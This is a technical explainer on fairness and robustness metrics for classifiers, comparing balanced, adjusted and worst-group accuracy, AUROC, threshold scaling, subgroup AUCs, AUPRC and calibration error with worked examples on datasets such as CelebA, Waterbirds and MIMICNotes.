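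| Average accuracy | 90% | 89.1% | 90.2% |
| Balanced accuracy | 90% | 90.0% | 90.4% |
| Adjusted accuracy | 50% | 50.4% | 50.2% |
| WGA | 0% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| AUROC | 90% | 92.9% | 92.8% |
| Worst-class precision | 13.5% | 12.5% | 13.6% |

The gap formula confirms the resemblance. With a 90:10 split in both classes, the difference between balanced and adjusted accuracy is 0.4 times the difference in accuracy between patients whose hospital matches their label and patients whose hospital doesn't. BSoftmax has a gap of 39.6 points between balanced and adjusted accuracy, so its accuracy on the two kinds of patients differs by 39.6 / 0.4 = 99 points. Averaged over the two groups of each kind, it correctly classifies about 99.9% of patients whose hospital matches their label and about 1% of the others.

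The network's AUROC is a little higher than the detector's, so it has probably learned something about pneumonia too. If it scored every Boston patient above every Stanford patient, an overall AUROC of 0.929 would require an AUROC of about 0.66 within each hospital, which is better than guessing but much worse than the overall figure.

When Yang and colleagues withheld the attribute labels from training and validation, seven of the 17 methods failed in the same way as these two networks. The seven had a balanced accuracy between 88% and 91%, an adjusted accuracy between 50% and 52%, and a WGA below 2%. This is probably because most of them balance the classes, and with balanced classes, predicting from the hospital alone is correct 90% of the time.

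Judging by balanced accuracy here can reverse the conclusion about which training is better. With attribute labels, GroupDRO has a balanced accuracy of 59.7%, an adjusted accuracy of 55.9% and a WGA of 19.3%. Without them, its balanced accuracy is 30 points higher, but its adjusted accuracy is lower and its WGA is zero. (The 19.3% is itself unstable, with a standard deviation of 13.7 points over three runs.)

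The balanced accuracy of 90% is correct for a population with this mix of patients, where the hospital detector would catch 90% of pneumonia cases. But a doctor works in one hospital, where the detector makes the same prediction for everyone. Adjusted accuracy reflects this because it is the mean of the balanced accuracies computed separately in each attribute group. In Boston the detector classifies every pneumonia patient correctly and every healthy patient incorrectly, for a balanced accuracy of 50%. At Stanford it does the reverse, which also gives 50%, so its adjusted accuracy is 50%.

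On this dataset, adjusted accuracy doesn't distinguish ERM from the hospital detector. ERM classifies every patient as healthy, so, like the detector, it gets two groups completely right and two completely wrong. Its adjusted accuracy is therefore 50.0%, the same as a coin flip would get. Balanced accuracy does separate ERM (50.0%) from the hospital detector (90%), so reporting both metrics is more informative than reporting either alone.

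### CelebA, a milder case

On CelebA, the effect of switching from ERM to GroupDRO depends a good deal on the weighting:

| CelebA | ERM | GroupDRO |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 95.1% | 91.4% |
| Balanced accuracy | 93.4% | 93.3% |
| Adjusted accuracy | 86.9% | 92.6% |
| WGA | 62.6% | 89.0% |

Average accuracy falls, balanced accuracy hardly changes and adjusted accuracy rises by almost six points. These four figures all depend on the same four group accuracies, and the test set's group sizes are known, so we can work backwards to the group accuracies. For ERM, the worst group is the blond men. For GroupDRO it can't be, because if accuracy on blond men were 89.0%, accuracy on some other group would have to be lower. The worst group must therefore be one of the two non-blond groups. The estimates below assume it is the non-blond women, because ERM also does worse on them than on non-blond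 men.

| Group | ERM | GroupDRO | Effect on balanced accuracy | Effect on adjusted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-blond women | 94% | 89% | −1.5 points | −1.3 points |
| Non-blond men | 98% | 93% | −1.0 | −1.2 |
| Blond women | 93% | 96% | +1.4 | +0.7 |
| Blond men | 63% | 92% | +1.0 | +7.4 |

GroupDRO predicts "blond" more often for everyone. In balanced accuracy, the lower accuracy on non-blond people cancels the higher accuracy on blond people. Adjusted accuracy rises because it gives the 180 blond men a quarter of the weight, and their accuracy goes up by about 30 points. Rounding in the published figures could shift some of the estimates by about two points, but this wouldn't change the explanation.

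Balanced accuracy is the more relevant metric for judging how well the classifier finds blond people in a population like CelebA's, and it shows that GroupDRO has changed little overall. But it barely reflects the largest change in the table, so it is less useful for judging whether the classifier works equally well for men and women. Adjusted accuracy gives more weight to the small group of blond men, which also makes it more sensitive to chance. One misclassified blond man lowers it by 0.14 points, about 54 times as much as one misclassified non-blond woman.

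### What a mean of recalls leaves out

Like WGA, balanced and adjusted accuracy are built from recalls alone, so neither changes with the base rate and neither can show a loss of precision. (Balanced accuracy does change if the mix of attributes *within* a class changes. Adjusted accuracy doesn't.)

Even at a fixed base rate, classifiers with the same balanced accuracy can differ widely in precision. Suppose one classifier has a recall of 100% and a false positive rate of 20%, while another has a recall of 80% and no false positives. Both have a balanced accuracy of 90%. If 10% of the examples are positive, the first has a precision of 36% and the second has a precision of 100%.

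Neither balanced accuracy nor adjusted accuracy reflects GroupDRO's loss of precision on CelebA and MIMICNotes. Both rise by more than 16 points on MIMICNotes, where the loss is largest. If a paper reported all three accuracies but not precision, the only sign of a problem would be a drop in average accuracy. That drop might alert a careful reader but wouldn't reveal that most of the predicted deaths are wrong.

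A mean can also hide one failing group. With G groups and an adjusted accuracy of m, the most that can be guaranteed about the worst group is

WGA ≥ G·m − (G − 1)

if this is above zero. With four groups, an adjusted accuracy of 90% guarantees a WGA of only 60%, and an adjusted accuracy of 75% guarantees nothing. ERM on CelebA is close to this worst case. Its 86.9% comes from one group at 62.6% and three that average 95%.

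*Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026) reports a Waterbirds model with 97.3% accuracy on landbirds on land and 56.5% on waterbirds on land. Depending on the other two groups, its adjusted accuracy could be as high as 88%. A high adjusted accuracy is a weaker guarantee of worst-group accuracy when there are more groups, because each group has a smaller share of the mean. With 20 groups, a model can have an adjusted accuracy of 95% with 0% accuracy on one group.

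### How closely the two measures follow WGA

Yang and colleagues found that balanced and adjusted accuracy both rise with WGA across their datasets. For adjusted accuracy, this is partly because the worst group's accuracy is one of the terms in the mean. If the other groups are already near 95%, most of the variation between methods comes from that term.

The correlation is weaker for balanced accuracy on two of the three datasets below. Each correlation covers the 19 methods in the detailed tables for models trained with attribute labels.

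| Dataset | Correlation of WGA with balanced accuracy | Correlation of WGA with adjusted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| CelebA | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| CXRMultisite | 0.21 | 0.76 |

The 0.76 correlation for balanced accuracy on CelebA also depends heavily on two methods that failed there, MMD and LfF. Without them, it drops to about 0.4, while the correlation for adjusted accuracy rises to 0.99. The other 17 methods have worst-group accuracies from 58% to 90%, but their balanced accuracies all lie between 90% and 94%.

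On CelebA and Waterbirds, methods that rank high on WGA usually rank high on adjusted accuracy too, so adjusted accuracy adds little. Balanced accuracy can be informative when the test set keeps the correlation between label and attribute, mainly when compared with adjusted accuracy. A large gap between the two suggests that the classifier depends on the attribute. Precision and calibration error add more information than balanced or adjusted accuracy, because recalls don't determine them.

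### Other meanings of "adjusted" and "average"

The name "adjusted accuracy" isn't standard. Yang and colleagues use it for accuracy on a group-balanced dataset, which is the meaning here. In scikit-learn, the balanced accuracy function has an option called "adjusted" that corrects for chance instead. It rescales the result so that random guessing scores 0 and a perfect classifier still scores 1:

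chance-corrected balanced accuracy = (balanced accuracy − 1/C) / (1 − 1/C)

With two classes, chance-corrected balanced accuracy is twice the balanced accuracy minus one. For BSoftmax on CXRMultisite it would be 80%, whereas the adjusted accuracy is 50.4%. The two are easier to confuse on CelebA, where they happen to be almost equal for ERM, at 86.8% and 86.9%. For GroupDRO they are 86.6% and 92.6%, so someone who mixed up the definitions could think that GroupDRO had made no difference.

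Sagawa and colleagues use "adjusted" differently, for a version of GroupDRO that adds a penalty of C/√n to each group's loss during training. Here n is the number of training examples in the group and C is a tuned constant. The "Adjusted" column in their results therefore contains ordinary average and worst-group accuracies for that training method.

"Average accuracy" is also ambiguous on Waterbirds. *Sufficient Invariant Learning for Distribution Shift* (2022) uses the same training-weighted average as Sagawa and colleagues, and *An Empirical Study on Distribution Shift Robustness* (2022) describes reporting worst-group accuracy and the training-weighted average as common practice. Yang and colleagues instead report the unweighted share of test images classified correctly. *DRoP* (2024), a paper on training with less data, computes both averages and describes the unweighted one as more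 standard.

Weighting groups by their share of the training set gives landbirds on land 73% of the total weight and waterbirds on land 1.2%, whereas adjusted accuracy gives each group 25%. This difference is one reason ERM's average accuracy is 97.0% in Sagawa and colleagues' results and 84.1% in Yang and colleagues', although the two teams also trained their networks differently. The choice of weights matters much less for DFR because its group accuracies are all similar.

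Some papers average accuracy over groups defined by an attribute alone, rather than by class and attribute together. *Chaos Is a LADDER* (2026) reports a "filtered average-group accuracy" for iWildCam, a dataset for identifying 182 classes of wildlife in camera-trap photographs. Each camera location is a group, and the metric is the mean accuracy over locations with at least 50 images. One location can contain many species, so its accuracy is not the recall of a single class, and a classifier can score well there by recognizing the most common animals. The metric therefore corrects for unequal numbers of photographs per location but not per species, although its name sounds similar to adjusted accuracy.

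## What does AUROC reveal, and how much of a gain is only a moved threshold?

Unlike most of the metrics discussed so far, AUROC doesn't depend on the decision threshold, because it measures only how well the classifier ranks positive examples above negative ones. Comparing it with worst-group accuracy helps show whether a training method made the network better at telling the classes apart or just made it predict one class more often. Moving the threshold of an ERM network achieves about 90% of GroupDRO's gain in worst-group accuracy on CelebA, but less than half on Waterbirds.

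### Gains with and without better ranking

Suppose an ERM network gives each CelebA photograph a probability of being blond, and someone lowers the threshold from 0.5 to 0.1. The network now labels more people blond, so WGA could rise by tens of points if the worst group was blond men. AUROC stays the same because the photographs' ranking by probability doesn't change.

Yang and colleagues report AUROC next to WGA for every method in SubpopBench:

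| Dataset | Change of method | WGA | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | ERM → GroupDRO | 62.6 → 89.0 | 98.4 → 98.1 |
| MIMICNotes | ERM → GroupDRO | 18.7 → 72.6 | 85.3 → 85.0 |
| CivilComments | ERM → GroupDRO | 63.7 → 70.6 | 90.0 → 88.8 |
| Waterbirds | ERM → GroupDRO | 69.1 → 78.6 | 91.0 → 95.5 |
| Waterbirds | ERM → DFR | 69.1 → 91.0 | 91.0 → 97.4 |

In the first three rows, WGA rises while AUROC falls slightly, but on Waterbirds both rise. The other methods follow the same pattern. On MIMICNotes, all 19 methods have an AUROC between 84.3% and 85.4%, but their WGA ranges from 5.3% to 73.1%. On CelebA, 16 of the 19 have an AUROC between 97.9% and 98.6%, but their WGA ranges from 57.8% to 90.4%. On Waterbirds, WGA and AUROC have a correlation of +0.86.

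AUROC can also show that a method failed only because of its threshold. On MIMICNotes, DFR has a WGA of 6.7% and an average accuracy of 43.1%, but its AUROC is 84.5%. It ranks patients almost as well as ERM does, so a better threshold would fix most of the problem.

A stable AUROC doesn't prove that only the threshold moved. One reason is that AUROC averages over all pairs of a positive and a negative example, and the worst group may appear in few of them. In CelebA's test set, for example, 6.8% of blond people are men. If a new method raised the share of correctly ranked pairs by ten percentage points for blond men, the overall AUROC would rise by only 0.7 points.

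The other reason is that AUROC depends on how the attribute is distributed within each class. A classifier that used only the background would have an AUROC of 0.5 on the Waterbirds test set, but 0.95 if the groups were mixed as in the training set. When the test data keep the correlation, a network that stops using the attribute loses information that helped it rank examples, and this loss can hide other improvements. This may have happened on CXRMultisite, where recognizing the hospital is enough for an AUROC of 0.90. GroupDRO raises WGA there from 0% to 19.3%, but lowers AUROC from 0.931 to 0.794.

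AUROC on a subset of images can clarify the overall AUROC. In the ISIC dataset, models classify skin lesions as benign or malignant, and coloured patches appear mostly next to benign lesions. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* reports an AUROC of 0.957 for ERM and 0.933 for GroupDRO on all images. On images without a patch, the two are practically equal, at 0.922 and 0.923. GroupDRO seems to have stopped the model from using the patches without making it any better at classifying the lesions.

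### Moving the threshold of an ordinary network

A more direct test is to take an ERM network, move its threshold and see how much WGA improves. Seo and Han (2024), in *Re-evaluating Group Robustness via Adaptive Class-Specific Scaling*, did this with a method they call robust scaling. It works as follows:

1. Train a network in the usual way.
2. Multiply its score for one class by a factor s, and predict whichever class then has the highest score.
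3. Repeat this for 401 values of s, from 1.05⁻²⁰⁰ to 1.05²⁰⁰, and record the average accuracy and WGA for each.
4. Choose the value with the highest WGA on the validation set and use it on the test set.

With two classes, this is the same as moving the threshold. If p is the network's probability for "blond", the scaled classifier predicts "blond" when s × p is greater than 1 − p, which means

p > 1 / (1 + s)

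Setting s = 1 gives the usual threshold of 0.5, and s = 9 gives 0.1. With more than two classes, Seo and Han choose the factors one class at a time, keeping earlier choices fixed.

The search takes a few seconds and requires no training. It needs attribute labels for the validation images, but the robust methods normally use these labels too, to choose their settings. A few labels can be enough. With 1% of CelebA's validation set, about 200 photographs, the scaled ERM network still had a WGA of 79.2%, though with a standard deviation of 10.3 points over three runs.

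Seo and Han tested the method on four datasets. In the fourth, FMoW, the network sorts satellite images from five world regions into 62 types of building or land use. The table shows WGA before and after scaling, and how much of the original gap between ERM and GroupDRO disappears when only ERM is scaled.

| Dataset | ERM | Scaled ERM | GroupDRO | Scaled GroupDRO | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
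| CelebA | 34.5% | 82.8% | 88.4% | 89.7% | 90% |
| CivilComments | 54.5% | 65.5% | 67.7% | 68.8% | 83% |
| Waterbirds | 76.3% | 81.6% | 88.0% | 89.1% | 45% |
| FMoW | 34.5% | 35.7% | 33.7% | 36.0% | no gap to close |

These results agree with the AUROC comparison. Scaling helps most on CelebA and CivilComments, where GroupDRO didn't improve AUROC, and less on Waterbirds, where GroupDRO did improve it. The 90% for CelebA depends on a weak starting point, since this ERM network has a WGA of 34.5%, compared with 62.6% for the larger one that Yang and colleagues trained.

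Comparing both methods after scaling is fairer because each then has a well-chosen threshold. GroupDRO still leads by 6.9 points on CelebA, 7.5 on Waterbirds, 3.3 on CivilComments and 0.3 on FMoW. These differences are the best estimate of what GroupDRO adds beyond moving the threshold.

Methods that don't use attribute labels in training come out worse. Seo and Han tested four of them on CelebA:

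| Method | WGA | WGA after scaling |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 34.5% | 82.8% |
| LfF (gives more weight to examples that a deliberately biased network finds hard) | 55.6% | 78.7% |
| Subsampling to equal class sizes | 65.7% | 80.8% |
| Class reweighting | 70.6% | 82.7% |
| JTT (trains a second network that gives more weight to the first one's mistakes) | 75.1% | 82.9% |

All four are at least 21 points better than ERM before scaling, but none is more than 0.1 points better after scaling. Class reweighting loses its advantage because giving blond people more weight in training makes the network predict "blond" more often, and so does multiplying its "blond" score afterwards. When Seo and Han plotted average accuracy against WGA, the class-reweighted network fell on the curve they had traced by scaling ERM.

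Changing a language model's prompt can shift its predictions in the same way, without any training. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026) examines prompt optimization, an automated search for instructions that make a language model more accurate. On one benchmark, the optimized prompts changed the balance between recall and the true negative rate but didn't raise balanced accuracy. On MultiNLI, however, balanced accuracy improved significantly in 15 comparisons, so prompt optimization can do more than shift this balance.

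### The price in average accuracy

Scaling raises WGA but lowers average accuracy, a tradeoff that is easy to miss in the main results table of Seo and Han's paper. For scaled ERM on CelebA, the table lists a WGA of 82.8% and an average accuracy of 95.8%, but no single classifier has both, because Seo and Han chose a separate scaling factor for each metric. The factor that is best for WGA gives an average accuracy of 92.2%, and the factor that is best for average accuracy gives a WGA of only 45.0%.

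They propose a metric called robust coverage to summarize the whole trade-off in one number. For each level of average accuracy c from 0 to 100%, it takes the highest WGA that any factor can achieve while keeping average accuracy at c or above. Coverage is the mean of these values:

coverage = mean over c of [max WGA(s) over all s with average accuracy(s) ≥ c]

On CelebA, coverage is 83.0% for ERM, 87.3% for GroupDRO and 77.3% for JTT. JTT does worse than ERM partly because its average accuracy never gets above about 90%, whichever factor is used.

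Coverage adds little information beyond the best WGA. The factor with the best WGA gives ERM an average accuracy of about 92%, so the maximum is the best WGA at every level of c below that, and the trade-off affects only the last few levels. A plot of the curve between 90% and 96% average accuracy would be more informative for someone choosing a threshold.

### Why one threshold is not enough on Waterbirds

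AUROC can't be calculated within a single group such as "waterbirds on land", because it compares positives with negatives and this group contains only positives. It can be calculated within an attribute group, such as all birds on land, which contains both labels.

But a classifier can rank the birds perfectly on each background and still fail, as in this invented example:

| | Scores of waterbirds | Scores of landbirds |
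|---|---|---|
| On water | 0.9, 0.8 | 0.7, 0.6 |
| On land | 0.5, 0.4 | 0.2, 0.1 |

On each background, both waterbirds score higher than both landbirds, so the AUROC is 1 on water and 1 on land. But the landbirds on water score higher than the waterbirds on land. Any shared threshold low enough to classify even one waterbird on land correctly also labels both landbirds on water as waterbirds, so WGA is 0% at every shared threshold. With a threshold of 0.75 on water and 0.3 on land, WGA would be 100%.

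Detecting this problem requires comparing examples across attribute groups. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, define three AUROCs for this purpose. For an attribute group g, they are:

- Subgroup AUC, which compares the positives in g with the negatives in g.
- BPSN AUC, which compares the positives outside g with the negatives in g. A low value means that negatives in g score too high and are likely to become false positives.
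- BNSP AUC, which compares the negatives outside g with the positives in g. A low value means that positives in g score too low and are likely to be missed.

(BPSN stands for "background positive, subgroup negative", and BNSP for the reverse. "Background" here means the rest of the data and has nothing to do with the background of an image.)

If g is the birds on water, the subgroup AUC in the example is 1, the BPSN AUC is 0 and the BNSP AUC is 1. The overall AUROC is a weighted mean of such comparisons. If A(a, b) is the AUROC for positives with attribute value a and negatives with attribute value b, then

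AUROC = sum over all a and b of (share of positives with a) × (share of negatives with b) × A(a, b)

The four comparisons in the example have equal weight, so the overall AUROC is (1 + 1 + 0 + 1)/4 = 0.75. The classifier ranks perfectly within each background and very badly across them, but a reader who saw only the overall AUROC would think it was mediocre.

ERM networks trained on Waterbirds appear to have a milder form of this problem. Seo and Han also tried scaling with a separate factor for each attribute value. They trained a second network to recognize the background and used its prediction to choose the factor for each test image. This raised ERM's WGA to 89.3%, compared with 81.6% for a single factor and 88.0% for GroupDRO. On CelebA, with separate factors for men and women, ERM's WGA reached 88.5%, about the same as GroupDRO's 88.4%.

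The ERM network could therefore already separate the birds well within each background. This fits Kirichenko and colleagues' finding that ERM's last layer gives too much weight to the background. If a water background adds a roughly fixed amount to every bird's score, raising the threshold for those images by the same amount cancels it out.

Recognizing the attribute is usually easy, so this version of scaling doesn't need many labels. On CelebA, attribute labels for 0.1% of the training images were enough to predict gender with 92.6% accuracy and to give ERM a WGA of 88.4%. Seo and Han also tried it without training a second network. They sorted images into 20 clusters by the network's internal features and chose a scaling factor for each cluster, which gave a WGA of 89.3% on Waterbirds and 87.2% on CelebA.

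### What scaling cannot repair

No choice of factors can change the ranking within an attribute group. A landbird on water and a waterbird on water have the same background and therefore the same threshold, so if the landbird scores higher, no threshold can classify both correctly. Scaling by cluster could separate them if they were in different clusters, but only by using differences that the network has already learned to represent.

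Seo and Han acknowledge that their method doesn't teach the network better features, and say that existing training methods may not either and may mostly adjust predictions. Their results support this for the four methods that don't use attribute labels on CelebA. The support is weaker for GroupDRO, which stays ahead of ERM when both are scaled with a single factor, although using a separate factor for each attribute value closes that gap too.

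Scaling also does not avoid the loss of precision that often comes with a higher WGA, because it too predicts the rare class more often. Using a different threshold for each group is harmless for bird photographs, but it may be unacceptable or illegal in decisions about people. Different thresholds for men and women, for example, mean treating two people with the same score differently because of their gender.

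### Toxic comments and the change of metric in WILDS

Borkan and colleagues developed their metrics for a problem much like the bird example. Perspective API, a service that scores how toxic online comments are, had learned to associate the names of frequently attacked groups with toxicity. To measure this, the researchers used 77,000 sentences built from templates. The sentences mention 50 identities, and half of the sentences are toxic.

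| Identity term in the sentence | Version | Subgroup AUC | BPSN AUC | BNSP AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "homosexual" | First | 0.98 | 0.43 | 1.0 |
| "homosexual" | Later | 1.0 | 0.91 | 1.0 |
| "gay" | First | 0.98 | 0.57 | 1.0 |
| "gay" | Later | 1.0 | 0.84 | 1.0 |

Among sentences containing the word "homosexual", the first version almost always scored the toxic ones higher than the harmless ones. But its BPSN AUC was 0.43, so a harmless sentence with this word scored higher than a toxic sentence without it more than half the time. The developers then added harmless training comments that mention the affected groups, and the later version did much better.

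The artificial sentences make the problem look simpler than it is. Borkan and colleagues also had people label 1.8 million real comments for toxicity, and 450,000 of those for the identities mentioned. Among short real comments about homosexuality, the first version gave toxic and harmless comments almost the same range of scores, so it ranked them badly even within that group. A separate threshold for that group would not have helped much.

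A perfect AUROC can also hide a smaller shift in scores. In one of their simulations, a group's scores are shifted upwards, but not far enough for its negatives to overtake positives elsewhere. All three AUCs are at least 0.99, since one well-placed threshold can still separate the classes. With a threshold slightly too low, however, all the false positives would come from that group. To detect such shifts, Borkan and colleagues compare positives with positives:

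positive average equality gap = ½ − P(a positive outside g scores higher than a positive in g)

The gap is 0 when neither set tends to score higher than the other. In this simulation, it is 0.42. The same formula applied to negatives gives the negative gap.

A public competition on the comment data combined these AUCs into a single score. As *Empirical Analysis of Multi-Task Learning for Reducing Model Bias in Toxic Comment Detection* (2019) describes, it used a power mean over nine identity groups. If m₁ to m₉ are the groups' AUCs, the power mean is

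M = [(m₁ᵖ + … + m₉ᵖ) / 9]^(1/p)

With a negative p, the lowest values count most. For example, the ordinary mean of 0.9 and 0.5 is 0.70, but their power mean with p = −5 is 0.57. The result falls between the ordinary mean and the minimum, so a single bad group lowers it a lot but doesn't determine it alone.

The *WILDS* version of this dataset, CivilComments, uses WGA instead. The WILDS team made this simplification after discussing it with the composite score's designers. They considered the two metrics similar in purpose because both measure whether a model works equally well for different identities.

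Unlike the AUCs, WGA depends on the classification threshold. On CivilComments, GroupDRO has a higher WGA than ERM but a lower overall AUROC, and scaling ERM closes 83% of the gap in WGA. A ranking of methods by WGA therefore partly reflects how often each one predicts "toxic" at the default threshold. A website that uses these scores would choose its own threshold, or might have moderators read the highest-scoring comments first. The AUCs are more relevant for these uses.

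### AUROC and the precision-recall curve

AUROC, like WGA, doesn't depend on the base rate, so it can't show when most positive predictions are wrong. Many researchers therefore prefer the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) when positives are rare. The curve plots precision against recall at every threshold. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) argues that this preference is mistaken as a general rule and can harm groups with a low base rate.

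They show that the two areas are closely related. Take the score of each positive example in turn as the threshold. AUROC is one minus the mean false positive rate at these thresholds, and AUPRC is the mean precision. For the ten-image example from the beginning, with waterbirds as the positive class:

| Waterbird whose score is the threshold | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 (on water) | 0/6 | 1/1 |
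| 0.80 (on land) | 0/6 | 2/2 |
| 0.60 (on water) | 1/6 | 3/4 |
| 0.30 (on land) | 3/6 | 4/7 |
| Mean | 0.17 | 0.83 |

AUROC and AUPRC are both 0.83 here. With ten copies of every landbird, AUROC would stay at 0.83, but AUPRC would drop to 0.59 because there would be ten times as many false positives.

The two metrics also weight mistakes differently. The classifier twice ranks a landbird immediately above a waterbird, once on water (0.70 against 0.60) and once on land (0.40 against 0.30). Swapping either pair raises AUROC to 0.875. But swapping the pair on water raises AUPRC to 0.89, while swapping the pair on land raises it only to 0.85. McDermott and colleagues prove that correcting any such mistake improves AUROC by the same amount, but improves AUPRC more when the mistake is higher in the ranking.

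This can disadvantage a group with few positives, because its members tend to have low scores. McDermott and colleagues prove that if the scores in such a group match the true probabilities, then as its base rate approaches zero, the mistake whose correction would raise AUPRC most is almost certain to be in the other group. Choosing between models by AUPRC therefore tends to favour the group where positives are common.

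They tested this with simulated data for two groups with base rates of 5% and 1%. At each step, they generated 15 random rearrangements of the ranking and kept the one with the best overall score. Selecting by AUROC improved the ranking within both groups. Selecting by AUPRC improved it in the group with the higher base rate and worsened it in the other.

The evidence from real data is weaker. McDermott and colleagues trained decision-tree models on four common fairness datasets, with sex and race as the attributes. High AUPRC was more strongly associated than high AUROC with an advantage for the higher-base-rate group when the two groups' base rates were very different, but the results were mixed when the base rates were closer. These results are consistent with the theorem, which only covers extreme differences, but they leave the size of the effect in a typical application uncertain.

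Computing AUPRC separately for each attribute group would avoid ranking one group's examples against another's, but the results would be hard to compare. A random ranking has an AUPRC roughly equal to the base rate, which in CelebA's test set is 20% for women and 2.3% for men. The men's AUPRC could therefore be much lower even if the network ranked both groups equally well. AUROC has the same chance level, 0.5, in every group, so it is better for comparing how well a classifier ranks examples within each group.

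AUPRC is more useful when only the top of the ranking matters, for example when a hospital has enough of a treatment for only a few patients and gives it to those with the highest scores. McDermott and colleagues consider it suitable when false positives are a serious problem and fairness between groups isn't a concern. If each group must get a fair share of the treatment, they recommend looking at mistakes near the top of each group's own ranking.

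## Why are group-robust classifiers often badly calibrated?

A classifier is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often cases turn out positive, so that about 90% of the cases it scores at 0.9 are positive. AUROC can't measure this because it depends only on the order of the scores. Group-robust training often makes calibration worse, mainly because it gives rare classes extra weight, which makes the network overestimate how common they are. A simple formula can correct most of this error without retraining, but it also undoes some of the gain in worst-group accuracy unless the decision threshold changes too.

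### Expected calibration error

The usual metric is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts predictions into bins by confidence, which is the probability the network gives to the class it predicts. In each bin it compares the mean confidence with the accuracy, and then it averages the gaps, weighted by the number of predictions n(m) in each bin m:

ECE = sum over bins m of n(m)/N × |accuracy(m) − mean confidence(m)|

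Here is an invented example with 100 predictions and three bins:

| Confidence | Predictions | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 to 0.67 | 20 | 60% | 55% | 5 points |
| 0.67 to 0.83 | 30 | 75% | 80% | 5 points |
| 0.83 to 1.00 | 50 | 95% | 80% | 15 points |

The ECE is 0.2 × 5 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.5 × 15 = 10%. Lower is better, and 0% is perfect.

A second version of ECE uses the probability of the positive class instead of the confidence, and compares it with the share of positives in each bin. With two classes, the two versions can disagree. Suppose 100 patients have a score of 0.9 and 80 of them are ill, while another 100 have a score of 0.1 and none are ill. The network overstates the risk by ten points for everyone, so the positive-class ECE is 10%. But its confidence is 90% for all 200 patients, and it is right about 180 of them, or 90%, so the confidence ECE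 is 0%. The documentation of calzone, a software package for measuring calibration, shows a smaller gap in a simulated subgroup, where ECE is 0.96% by confidence and 1.21% by class probability.

### Three faults of ECE

The ECE depends on the choice of bins. If the three bins above were merged into one, the mean confidence would be 82% and the accuracy 75%, so the ECE would drop from 10% to 7%. The middle bin is underconfident and the others are overconfident, so their errors partly cancel when the bins are merged.

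ECE is also too high in small samples, so it can make a small group look badly calibrated just because it is small. Even if a network is perfectly calibrated, the share of positives in a bin differs from the stated probability by chance, and ECE counts every difference as an error. With 200 examples spread evenly over ten bins of scores between 0 and 1, a perfectly calibrated network would have a positive-class ECE of about 7% on average. With 20,000 examples, it would be about 0.7%. The bias is largest for the best-calibrated networks, because chance can only widen a true gap of zero, while it is about as likely to shrink a large gap as to widen it.

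Finally, opposite errors in two attribute groups can cancel in the overall ECE. Suppose a network gives each of 100 men and 100 women a score of 0.7, and 90 of the men but only 50 of the women are positive. Overall, 140 of the 200 people (70%) are positive, so the ECE is 0%, even though it is 20% within each group.

### Calibration within attribute groups

To detect such errors, one can compute ECE separately for each attribute value a and report the highest value:

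ECE(a) = sum over bins m of n(m, a)/n(a) × |share of positives(m, a) − mean score(m, a)|

Calibration, like precision, has to be measured on groups that contain both labels, because splitting the data by label as well would make even a perfectly calibrated classifier look bad. If 100 birds each get a waterbird score of 0.8 and 80 of them are waterbirds, the score is exactly right. But if we split those birds by label, the share of waterbirds is 100% in one group, 20 points above the score, and 0% in the other, 80 points below it.

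ECE for an attribute group can still be low when the group's rare high scores are inaccurate. CelebA's test set has 7,715 men. If a network gave 200 of them a 90% chance of being blond and only 100 were blond, this would add only about one point to the men's ECE (200/7,715 × 40 points), although these may be the only men the network classifies as blond. A plot of observed frequency against predicted probability for each attribute group would show the problem.

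Multicalibration means calibration across many overlapping subpopulations at once. Meta's *Source code for mcgrad.metrics* includes metrics for it, including a cumulative one that adds up errors in order of score and so needs no bins. Good calibration in every attribute group usually rules out equal error rates across those groups.

### The Brier score and log loss

A low ECE doesn't mean a classifier is useful. On CXRMultisite, about 13.5% of the Boston patients and 0.2% of the Stanford patients have pneumonia. A network that gave every patient the rate for their hospital would be perfectly calibrated overall and within each hospital. But its WGA would be 0%, because it would never give anyone a probability of pneumonia above 0.5.

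The Brier score and log loss measure calibration and discrimination together. For a label y that is 1 for positives and 0 for negatives, and a stated probability p,

Brier score = mean of (p − y)²

log loss = − mean of [y × ln(p) + (1 − y) × ln(1 − p)]

Lower is better for both, and a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probability. The next table compares three ways of predicting death for 1,000 patients, 95 of whom die. The first gives everyone the average risk. The second gives 100 patients a risk of 50% and the other 900 a risk of 5%, which match the actual death rates in those groups. The third ranks patients in the same order but gives the two groups risks of 90.5% and 33.4%.

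| | ECE | AUROC | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same risk for everyone | 0% | 0.50 | 0.086 | 0.31 |
| Two levels of risk | 0% | 0.74 | 0.068 | 0.25 |
| Two levels, overstated | 30% | 0.74 | 0.157 | 0.52 |

ECE doesn't separate the first two and AUROC doesn't separate the last two, but the Brier score and log loss separate all three. By both of those measures, the overstated risks are worse than having no information about individual patients, at least for someone who takes the probabilities at face value.

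Both scores are hard to compare between groups with different base rates, because rare outcomes are easier to predict well on average. Predicting the average risk for every patient gives a log loss of 0.31 if 9.5% of patients die, but 0.06 if 1% do. It is more informative to compare two classifiers on the same group, or to compare each group's score with the score from predicting that group's base rate for everyone in it.

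### How balancing the classes changes the probabilities

The third row of the table is what class balancing would do to the second. To see why, let L be how many times more likely an input x is among positives than among negatives:

L = P(x | positive) / P(x | negative)

By Bayes' rule, the odds that x is positive are the odds given by the base rate, multiplied by L:

true odds = b/(1 − b) × L

Now suppose training gives both classes equal total weight, either by reweighting or by resampling. In the weighted data the base rate is one half, so the first factor is 1 and the odds are simply L. A network that fits these data perfectly therefore reports

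reported odds = true odds × (1 − b)/b

On MIMICNotes, where about 9.5% of patients die, this factor is 0.905/0.095, or about 9.5. If a patient's true probability of death is 0.10, the odds are 1/9. Multiplying the odds by 9.5 gives 1.06, which is a reported probability of 0.51.

| True probability | Reported after class balancing |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.088 |
| 0.05 | 0.334 |
| 0.10 | 0.514 |
| 0.20 | 0.704 |
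| 0.50 | 0.905 |

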